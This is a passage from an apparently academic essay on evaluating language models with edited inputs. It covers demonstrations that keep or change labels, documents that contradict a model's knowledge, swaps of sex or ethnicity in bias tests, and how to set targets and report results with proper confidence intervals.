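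The test on edited sentences checks whether the edited demonstrations had simply confused the models. For 11 of the 15 models, accuracy on these sentences was higher with edited demonstrations than with clean ones. Llama-2-7B's accuracy rose from 48.0% to 88.7%, so it had not lost the ability to classify sentences.

The same results show that clean demonstrations can also mislead models. Llama-2-7B scored 93.6% on the edited sentences with no demonstrations, and adding 32 clean, correct ones cut its score almost in half. Eleven of the 15 models did worse on edited sentences with clean demonstrations than with none.

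Two small models don't fit this pattern. When their demonstrations matched the edited test, accuracy on that test fell from 46.1% to 28.8% for Gemma-4-2B and from 39.2% to 15.8% for Qwen3.5-2B. Because the task has only two labels, every wrong answer is the label the sentence had before the edit, so Qwen3.5-2B gave the old label to about 84% of the edited sentences after 32 sentiment-reversed examples.

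A modest number of edited demonstrations may even help if the model will face both original and edited sentences. Replacing eight of the 32 demonstrations with edited ones lowered Gemma-4-4B's score on the original test by 0.4 points and raised its score on the edited test from 41.4% to 75.9%. Qwen2.5-32B's score on the edited test rose from 37.3% to 85.2%, with no loss on the original test. This resembles what Kaushik and colleagues found when they trained models on both the original and edited versions of their reviews.

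### Correct demonstrations and useful ones

Qiu and colleagues explain their results by separating two properties of a demonstration. It is correct if its target is the one the task mapping assigns. Its usefulness, which they call utility, is the difference it makes to the model's error rate:

utility of demonstration i = R(D without i) − R(D)

D is the full set of demonstrations, and R is the expected error rate on some chosen population of questions. If the model is wrong 10% of the time without a demonstration and 12% of the time with it, the demonstration's utility is −2 percentage points, even if the demonstration is correct. Unlike correctness, which can be judged from the pair alone, utility depends on the model, the other demonstrations and the questions. The same demonstration can therefore have positive utility for one set of questions and negative for another.

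They propose that a correct edit might have negative utility because it shifts what they call contextual evidence. On this account, a model uses demonstrations to infer the task, what kind of input is likely, and which features of the text matter. Clean and edited demonstrations follow the same task mapping but come from different input distributions, P₀ and P₁. If a share ρ of the demonstrations is edited, the model's evidence is the mixture (1 − ρ)P₀ + ρP₁. With many negated examples, a model might infer that reversals are common and apply one to sentences that contain no negation.

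A model may not give every demonstration equal weight, so the theory replaces ρ with m, the total weight on edited demonstrations. Removing an edited demonstration of weight w and rescaling the other weights changes m to (m − w)/(1 − w). For small changes, this gives

utility ≈ −[w(1 − m)/(1 − w)] × dR/dm

where dR/dm is the rate at which the error grows as m increases. If more edited evidence means more errors, each edited demonstration has negative utility.

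Llama-2-7B's error rate rose from 5.0% with half the demonstrations edited to 43.1% with all of them edited, or about 76 percentage points per unit of m. If all 32 demonstrations have equal weight and 24 are edited, then w = 1/32, m = 0.75, and the factor in brackets is about 0.008. Each edited demonstration therefore adds roughly 0.6 percentage points to the error rate.

The approximation fails when every demonstration is edited. At m = 1 the factor is zero, so each demonstration should have no effect, but Llama-2-7B did worst there, scoring 39.5 points lower than with no demonstrations. The approximation assumes that the error rate depends only on the mixture, so it gives the same error rate for one edited demonstration as for 32, and it can't represent an empty prompt. The original definition of utility doesn't have this problem.

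The experiments don't measure utility as defined, either. They replace a clean demonstration with an edited one, which removes whatever the clean one contributed. If a clean example improves accuracy by two points and an edited one by half a point, replacing the clean one with the edited one lowers accuracy, even though both are useful. To measure utility, the evaluator has to delete the demonstration without replacing it.

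No one can observe m directly either, because the weights in the theory aren't the model's attention scores. Qiu and colleagues looked for indirect evidence by changing where the edited demonstrations appeared. With 24 of 32 demonstrations edited, Llama-2-7B scored 88.2% when the edited ones were in random positions and 77.6% when they came last. They take this as a sign that smaller models give more weight to recent examples.

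But a block of edits in the middle of the prompt was even worse, at 74.8%, and one at the start gave 81.1%, so grouping the edits may matter as well as their distance from the question. Llama-3.1-8B showed the opposite pattern, scoring 83.4% with the edits first and 97.1% with them last. One could choose weights afterwards to fit either model, which makes the theory hard to refute. Qiu and colleagues describe it as an explanatory abstraction, not a full account of the mechanism.

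### Reasoning demonstrations with kept answers

For reasoning tasks, Qiu and colleagues used edits that kept the original answer. Their logic problems come from ProverQA, a dataset with easy, medium and hard levels that require different numbers of reasoning steps. Each prompt had eight demonstrations, each with worked reasoning. The edits added distracting facts and shuffled the premises but did not change the reasoning.

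Accuracy fell much less than in the worst sentiment results. On the easy problems, editing all eight demonstrations changed no model's accuracy by more than 1.3 percentage points. On the hard problems, accuracy fell from 74.5% to 67.6% for Qwen2.5-14B and from 57.8% to 51.9% for Llama-3.1-8B. The paper describes the Qwen2.5-14B result as a 9.3% drop, which is a relative change equal to 6.9 percentage points.

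Most of these edited demonstrations were less useful than clean ones but still better than none. Qwen2.5-14B scored 56.5% on the hard problems without demonstrations, 11.1 points below its score with eight edited ones. Nine of the 12 models did better on the hard problems with edited demonstrations than with none. Of the other three, Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3.5-9B did slightly worse even with clean demonstrations than with none, so the edits can't be the only reason. Llama-3.1-8B was the only model that clean demonstrations helped and edited ones hurt.

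The arithmetic test added irrelevant numbers to its 16 demonstrations and covered only the Llama-2 models from 2023. On complex problems, the smallest model, with 7 billion parameters, fell from 50.5% to 28.2%, while the two larger ones stayed level or improved slightly. On simple problems, the smallest and largest models lost 9.4 and 6.4 points, and the middle one gained 1.5.

The study can't separate the effect of changing the target from other differences between the tasks, so these figures aren't evidence that recomputing the target does more harm than keeping it. The edits always changed the label in the sentiment task and never changed the answer in the reasoning tasks. The tasks also differed in the number of demonstrations and the kind of edit, and the reasoning demonstrations included written explanations.

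There is also reason to doubt that a changed target has any effect of its own, because the prompt contains only the finished demonstration, not the original it was made from. "I can't say this film is wonderful", labelled negative, is the same example whether a researcher produced it by editing a positive sentence or found it in a review. Updating the label can affect the model only through what ends up in the prompt, such as the number of negative labels or the words beside them.

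### Other explanations for the sentiment results

The demonstration pairs are correct, so label corruption did not cause the losses on sentiment. Several other explanations remain. One is that the edited prompts repeat a negating construction that the original test sentences lack, and a model might handle any repeated and unusual construction badly.

A more specific possibility is that the model responds to words of praise such as "wonderful" without processing the "can't" that negates them. The edited demonstrations place these words beside the label "negative", so a correctly labelled negation would have the same effect as a flipped label. Llama-3.1-8B's fall to 66.0% with correct labels would then have the same cause as its fall to 47.4% in Krishna Kumar's experiment with flipped labels.

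This can't fully explain every model's results. Suppose the two test sets consist of matching pairs with opposite labels. A model that ignored the negation would give both sentences in a pair the same answer, so its two accuracies would add up to 100%. With all demonstrations edited, Llama-2-7B's add up to 145.6%, so it must have been right on both sentences in at least 45.6% of the pairs. Qwen3.5-2B's add up to only 107.9%, so it may have given both sentences the same answer in most pairs. But it mostly followed the surface wording even after the demonstrations had linked praise to "negative", which neither the evidence-shift theory nor the flipped-label explanation predicts.

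The balance of labels could matter too. Liu (2026), in *In-Context Fixation*, gave six small models eight demonstrations that all had the same label. Accuracy on test items of the other class fell to 12% or less, compared with 51% to 86% when the labels were balanced. Qwen3-8B got 42% of those items right when seven of the eight labels were the same, and none when all eight were.

Qiu and colleagues don't report how many of their original sentences were positive. If most were, reversing them would have produced mostly negative ones, which could have pushed models towards answering "negative". If the originals were evenly split, the reversed ones would be too. The 145.6% total shows that Llama-2-7B didn't answer "negative" every time, but it might have been biased towards that answer. Reporting accuracy separately for positive and negative test sentences would show whether it was, without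 a new experiment.

The Llama-2 models also received prompts in plain text, while the others received the chat format they were trained on. Liu found that instruction-tuned models tended to repeat the demonstrated label when given plain text, and that the chat format reduced this tendency in one Llama model. Some of the gap between Llama-2 and the newer families may therefore come from the prompt format.

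### Arms that would separate the causes

An experiment could distinguish these explanations by adding conditions, or arms, built from the same starting sentences. Here is a possible set for "I can say this film is wonderful".

| Edited demonstration | Label shown | Label correct? | Contains a negation? | Praise beside "negative"? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I can't deny this film is wonderful" | positive | yes | yes | no |
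| "I can say this film is dreadful" | negative | yes | no | no |
| "I can't say this film is wonderful" | negative | yes | yes | yes |
| "I can't say this film is wonderful" | positive | no | yes | no |

If "can't deny" did as much damage as "can't say" with its correct label, the repeated negation would be the likely cause. If only "can't say" did damage, the likely cause would be the pairing of praise with the label "negative". The "dreadful" sentence has a new label but is otherwise an ordinary negative example, so it should be harmless if changing the label has no effect of its own.

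Comparing the last two rows would show whether a model accounts for the negation. If it does, it should perform better with the correct label, but if it overlooks "can't", it should perform better with the wrong label, which pairs "wonderful" with "positive" as usual.

That comparison might also explain a conflict over model size. *Why Larger Language Models Do In-context Learning Differently?* (Shi, Wei and colleagues, 2024) starts from the observation that larger models tend to be more sensitive to noise in the prompt. In the sentiment experiment, the larger models were mostly more stable. Both could be true if larger models learn more readily from demonstrations, so that false labels hurt them more, and also interpret negations more accurately, so that correct labels on negated sentences hurt them less.

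Every arm should have the same number of positive and negative labels. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) balances labels wherever possible in demonstrations that mix real and counterfactual images, so that a change in how often each answer appears can't account for the result.

For the reasoning tasks, length is the main thing to control, since distracting facts make the demonstrations longer. *Revisiting LLMs as Context Engineers* (2026) finds that demonstrations can cause errors both by lengthening the prompt and by distracting the model from the problem it has to solve. A control condition with harmless padding of the same length would help separate these effects.

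Another option is to block the model's access to the demonstrations without changing the prompt's length. *Few-Shot Degradation Is Not What It Seems* (2026) did this by cutting off attention from the final position in the prompt to all the demonstrations. Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy rose from 55.9% to 59.3%, slightly above the 58.3% it scored without demonstrations. In that model, the harm came from the demonstrations' content, not their length. The result comes from a single compressed model, so the experiment is more useful as a method than as a general finding.

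An evaluator could use arithmetic problems to compare kept and recomputed targets directly. In one of the paper's demonstrations, a park has 33 oak trees and workers cut down 18, leaving 15. One arm could add the height of the trees and keep the answer. Another could change 18 to 16, update the worked subtraction and give the answer as 17. A third could do both. If every arm used the same starting problems, test questions and number of demonstrations, the evaluator could see whether the loss comes from the distracting number or the new answer.

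## Stating the task and designing the evaluation

Whether an edit changes the correct answer depends on the task. Suppose someone changes a fact in a document and then asks a language model about it. If the task is to answer from the document, the correct answer changes and the evaluator recomputes the target. If the task is to answer truthfully even when the document is false, the target stays the same. The document and question can be identical in both cases, so the evaluator has to state the task mapping before deciding whether to recompute the target or keep it fixed.

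### Documents that contradict the facts

In *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021) tested whether models answer from the passage they are given. They took questions whose answer was a name, date or number and replaced every mention of that answer in the passage. In one edited passage, the United States declared war on Taiwan in 1917, so the target for "Who did US fight in world war 1?" changed from Germany to Taiwan. They scored only questions that the model had answered correctly from the unedited passage.

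One version of T5, an early language model, was trained on Natural Questions and another on NewsQA. The Natural Questions version rarely gave the new answer more than half the time, and it gave the old one up to 20% of the time. The NewsQA version gave the old answer up to 75% of the time. Old answers were most common on questions that were in the training data or similar to it.

Longpre and colleagues summarise such results with a memorization ratio, the number of old answers divided by the total number of old and new answers, or s/(s + a) in the earlier notation. The ratio excludes all other answers, so a model that gives the old answer 10% of the time, the new one 10% and something else 80% has a memorization ratio of 50% but an original-answer retention rate of 10%.

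Adding edited passages with recomputed targets to the training data cut the ratio from 27.1% to 1.9% on test questions whose answers also appeared in the training set. But this training teaches a model to rely on the document it is given, which would be a mistake if the task required it to reject false documents.

In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) gave models the same passages, which conflicted with the models' existing knowledge, with different instructions. In one example, a model's existing knowledge is that most residents of a village work in fishing, but the passage mentions IT, medicine and trading. If the instruction is to use only the passage, the correct answer is IT, medicine and trading. If it is to ignore the passage and use existing knowledge, the correct answer is fishing. If it is to combine the two sources, the model has to give both answers.

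GPT-5.2 had trouble with the first two instructions. When told to use its own knowledge, it was right 89.2% of the time with a passage that agreed with that knowledge, 33.7% with a plausible contradiction and 71.8% with an implausible one. When told to use only the passage, its accuracy was about 31 points lower with an implausible contradiction than with an agreeing passage.

The same edit can also raise accuracy on one task and lower it on the other. When Sun and colleagues added an explanation to the plausible contradictions, Qwen2.5-14B's accuracy rose from 70.2% to 85.5% on the passage-only task and fell from 25.7% to 4.1% on the own-knowledge task.

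In the own-knowledge task, the target is whatever the model consistently believed beforehand, so each model has its own targets and its own test set. The test sets range from 177 questions for OLMo2-7B to 7,250 for GPT-5.2. The task doesn't test truthfulness, which would require targets that don't depend on the model.

In *RAGStress*, Yang, Ma and Du (2026) used such targets to study retrieval-augmented generation, in which a search program fetches documents for the model to use. They took 700 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark covering 57 subjects, and supplied documents that contained either the correct answer or a plausible wrong one. They always scored the model against the original correct answer. The last column averages three levels of severity.

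| Model | No documents | Correct documents | Documents with a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.6% | 99.7% | 74.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86.7% | 99.4% | 52.2% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 77.1% | 99.9% | 50.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 83.1% | 100.0% | 29.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 42.3% | 98.6% | 27.2% |

Qwen3-32B could answer most of the questions without documents, so a lack of knowledge doesn't explain its fall to 29.9% accuracy. But whether the fall is a failure depends on the task, and the prompt didn't tell the models whether to trust the documents. If the task had been to answer from the documents, every factually correct answer would have been wrong. Opus could then have scored at most 25.3%, and Qwen up to 70.1%. The results show which source each model favours by default, and an evaluator who wanted models to follow the documents might rank them in the opposite order.

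Researchers use the word "faithful" in two opposing ways, so it doesn't specify which answer is correct. Yang and colleagues write that "a faithful reader must override the context" when a document is wrong. In the dataset *Faithfulness-QA* (2026), the faithful answer is the one in the altered passage. The dataset also stores the original answer, so an evaluator can score the same response against either answer.

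The prompt should state the mapping too. *Two Views, Two Strengths* (2026) does this by telling the model to answer "using only the passage, even if the passage contradicts what you know". An evaluator can also test whether a model follows or ignores the context when told to. *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It* (Minder, Du et al., 2024) gave models a false statement such as "Paris is in England" and asked where Paris is. It counted an item as correct only if the model answered "England" when told to follow the statement and "France" when told to ignore it. After training on this task, versions of Llama, Mistral and Gemma scored 85% to 95%.

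### Swapping a person's sex or ethnicity

Tests for bias often change an applicant's sex or ethnicity and expect the model's decision to stay the same. Such a change is a strict label-preserving perturbation only if the attribute is irrelevant to the task. In Cyberey and colleagues' auditing method, the auditor therefore specifies in advance whether the output should depend on an attribute. In their admissions example, as in many hiring decisions, a missing qualification should lower an applicant's score, but gender shouldn't affect it.

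Changing a protected attribute can sometimes change the correct answer. Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, point out that US law lets employers consider a protected attribute in some cases, such as when it is a necessary qualification for the job. One of their test questions is about a synagogue hiring an executive director. They reviewed 37 fairness benchmarks for language models and found that 32 treated any difference between groups as a fault.

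Wang and colleagues' benchmarks each contain 1,000 questions where the group should matter and 1,000 where it shouldn't. A model that always answered "no difference" would score 0% on the first half and 100% on the second. Some of the target answers come from law or statistics. Others depend on values, such as whether an employer should make a special effort to recruit from an under-represented group, and they accept that users may disagree with those values. For such questions, the evaluator has to state the values before defining the target answer.

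In a follow-up, *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had models first decide whether the group difference mattered and then answer. On questions where the difference did matter, this method gave the best results in 28 of 40 combinations of model and dataset. They conclude that models often treat groups equally by default even when they can recognise a relevant difference.

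Sex matters more often in medicine. Young and Matthews (2026), in *EQUITRIAGE*, asked five models to rate the urgency of emergency cases from 1 to 5, then swapped each patient's sex and first name. They excluded 22 of the 9,368 cases because the complaint involved pregnancy or a sex-specific organ. In the other 9,346 pairs, they treated any change in the rating as a sign of sensitivity to gender.

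This filter removes implausible swaps, but it may not remove every swap that changes the correct rating. Some of the remaining patients have abdominal pain, which in a young woman can be a sign of an ectopic pregnancy, a medical emergency, so some of the changes in rating could be justified. A comparison with a "blind" version of the test suggests that others have nothing to do with sex.

| Model | Rating changed, sex and name shown | Rating changed, blind version | Ratio of changes against women to changes against men, sex and name shown |
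|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 11.7% | 0.5% | 1.34 |
| GPT-4.1-Nano | 9.9% | 4.8% | 1.11 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12.0% | 11.9% | 2.15 |
| Mistral-Small-3.2 | 12.7% | 13.5% | 0.92 |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 43.8% | 63.5% | 0.92 |

A change counts against women if the female version of the case gets the less urgent rating. The blind version leaves out the patient's name, sex and age, so the two texts in each pair should be identical, and any differences between their ratings would be random variation. For three of the five models, these differences were about as common as, or more common than, changes after a swap, so the overall rate of change is weak evidence that sex affected these models' ratings.

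The direction of the changes is better evidence. DeepSeek-V3.1 gave the female version the less urgent rating 2.15 times as often as the male version, and this ratio fell to 1.00 in the blind test. The risk of ectopic pregnancy can't explain the difference, because it would make the woman's case more urgent.

The rate of change also says nothing about accuracy because, like prediction-change risk, it doesn't involve a target.

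### A procedure for choosing the target

The evaluator can settle these questions in four steps:

1. State the task mapping and the output to be scored, including whether the model may decline to answer.
2. Define the allowed edits.
3. Decide whether any allowed edit can change the correct answer.
4. If none can, prove it or check it, and keep the original target. If some can, recompute the target for every edited input. Discard any input whose target nobody can establish.

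For the problem "There are 4 marbles. 7 more are added. How many are there?", the task is to give the number of marbles that follows from the text. The answer must be a whole number or "cannot tell".

| Edit | Can it change the answer? | How to establish the target | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reword the problem | not if the wording keeps both numbers and the addition | have someone check the new wording | 11 |
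| Add the marbles' weight | not if the new text leaves the count alone | check that it adds or removes no marbles | 11 |
| Change 7 to 9 | yes | calculate 4 + 9 | 13 |
| Delete the 7 | yes | confirm that the text no longer determines the total | cannot tell |

The first two edits are strict label-preserving perturbations and the last two are label-updating. As with the routing problems, the classification depends on the required output. If the question were whether there are more than 10 marbles, changing 7 to 9 would preserve the label.

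The exact form of an edit also matters. Deleting only the 7 leaves "more are added", which makes the total unknown, but deleting the whole sentence leaves 4 marbles and the answer 4. Edits can interact. In the version used by Qiu and colleagues, the first 4 marbles weigh 50 kg and the new ones bring the total to 100 kg. These weights don't affect the answer while the 7 is there. If someone then deletes the 7, a reader who assumes all the marbles weigh the same can work out that there are 8. The evaluator should therefore check the final text, not each edit separately.

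A claim that an edit preserves the answer "by construction" needs the same care. *It's the Decoding Format, Not the Perturbation* (2026) makes this claim for edits to images in question answering, including crops towards the area that a simple program picks out as relevant. A crop preserves the answer if it keeps the evidence, but the program could pick the wrong area. The paper also has a useful control that deliberately removes the evidence and checks that support for the correct answer falls.

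### Inputs left with no answer

An input with no answer can stay in the test if the model is allowed to decline. *Two Views, Two Strengths* tells the model to reply "unknown" when the passage doesn't contain the answer. *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs* (2026) pairs a passage that contains the key information with one that lacks it, so the model should answer on the first passage and abstain on the second. If it gives the original answer on both, it may be relying on memory. In the marble problem, a model that still answers 11 after someone deletes the 7 has either recalled the number or guessed it.

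If the prompt demands a number, no response to the problem without the 7 is correct, and the evaluator should discard it.

The task mapping also determines whether abstaining is correct. *In RAG We Trust?* (Fasolino, 2026) tested a small Llama model on fact-checking. The model was right 83.7% of the time without documents, but abstained on every claim when given irrelevant ones. Abstaining is correct if the task is to answer from the documents, but a failure if the task is to judge whether the claim is true.

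Some edits remove the answer by accident. In one example from Longpre and colleagues, the question is what lies east of the Jordan River, and the answer is Jordan. Their program replaced "Jordan" with "His Airness" throughout the passage, so the text described the "His Airness River" instead of the river in the question. A careful reader couldn't have got the new target answer, "His Airness", from the text.

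An edit can also keep too much of the original. One type of edit in *RAGStress* was meant to replace a document's content with uninformative filler. Yet Llama 3.1 8B answered 42.3% of questions correctly without documents and 89% to 97% with the edited documents, so most of those documents must still have contained the answer or strong clues to it.

Recording what each edit changed can catch such problems. Fasolino found that a programming error had put one corrupted passage into the supposedly clean baseline of an earlier version of the study. The new version logs how many passages each rule modified.

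### What to report

The evaluator should report the share of edits that changed the correct answer, q in the earlier notation, and the error rate of the oracle that supplied the targets. People can estimate that error rate by checking a sample, as in the audits of text attacks. In a check by Longpre and colleagues, human answers agreed with the new target 82% of the time for the edited passages, compared with 91% agreement for the original passages. A perfect reader might therefore appear to lose about nine points after the edits. Each figure comes from only 80 to 100 examples, so the true gap could be quite different.

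A language model used as the oracle can apply the wrong task mapping. Sun and colleagues had GPT-4o judge answers that were supposed to come from a passage. One passage recommended sandpaper and motor oil for toothache, and GPT-4o marked an answer based on it as incorrect because the advice was dangerous. On 50 examples, GPT-4o's agreement with people had a Cohen's kappa of 0.79, compared with 0.90 for people's agreement with one another, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement.

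Evaluations should score edits that keep the correct answer separately from edits that change it, because opposite failures can produce the same pooled score. The next table uses invented numbers. Each model gets 1,000 problems, each with one edit that keeps the answer and one that changes it.

| Model | Right when the answer is kept | Right when the answer changes | Pooled score | Right on both versions |
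|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, which often overlooks edits | 96% | 44% | 70% | 43% |
| B, which overreacts to edits | 50% | 90% | 70% | 45% |
| C, which finds some problems too hard | 70% | 70% | 70% | 66% |

All three models have a pooled score of 70%, but A misses changes that affect the correct answer, B responds to changes that don't, and C mostly gets both versions of a problem right or both wrong. The last column distinguishes C from the other two, but the two separate scores are needed to tell A from B.

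The pooled score also depends on what share of the edits change the answer. If 20% did, A would score 85.6% and B 58%. If 80% did, A would score 54.4% and B 82%. An evaluator could therefore make either model look better just by changing that share.

Confidence intervals should treat all variants of one problem as a group. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an evaluator writes ten variants of each of 100 problems and a model gets 80% of the 1,000 right. If the results were independent, the 95% interval would be about ±2.5 percentage points. But a model that fails one variant of a problem is more likely to fail the others. With m variants per problem and a correlation of ρ between their results, the variance is larger by a factor of

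1 + (m − 1)ρ

If ρ is 0.5, the factor is 5.5 and the interval widens to about ±5.8 points. If the variants of each problem always succeed or fail together, there are only 100 independent results and the interval is ±7.8 points.

The evaluator can compute the interval without estimating ρ by using a bootstrap, which draws original problems at random, with replacement, and includes every variant of each problem drawn. The evaluator recalculates the score for each sample, repeats this thousands of times and takes the interval from the spread of the scores. Young and Matthews did this with 10,000 samples of their pairs. They also compared models on the same cases with McNemar's test, which uses only the cases where the two models' results differ.

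### Which claims each design supports

| Design | What a failure can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Edits that keep the answer | The model is sensitive to irrelevant changes | Whether it notices relevant ones |
| Edits that change the answer | The model didn't reach the new answer | Whether it missed the edit, recalled the old answer or found the new problem harder |
| Both kinds, made from the same problems | Whether the model tends to overlook edits or overreact to them | How it handles other kinds of edit |
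| False document, with an instruction to answer from it | The model didn't follow the document | Whether it can resist false documents when it should |
| False document, with an instruction to answer truly | The model didn't give the true answer | Whether it knew that answer in the first place |
| Swap of an attribute shown to be irrelevant | The model depends on something it should ignore, if random variation can't explain the change | Whether either of its answers is correct |
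| Evidence removed, with permission to decline | The model answers without support | Whether it recalled the answer or guessed |

The table excludes tests in which the model gets a false document and no instruction about which source to trust. Without a stated task, no answer can be counted as a failure, but these tests can still show which source the model prefers.

For the test that asks for the true answer, the evaluator can check which questions the model can already answer by asking them without documents. Llama 3.1 8B got more than half of the *RAGStress* questions wrong without documents, so many of its errors with false documents can't be evidence that the documents misled it. The clearest evidence comes from questions that a model answers correctly without documents and incorrectly with false ones.
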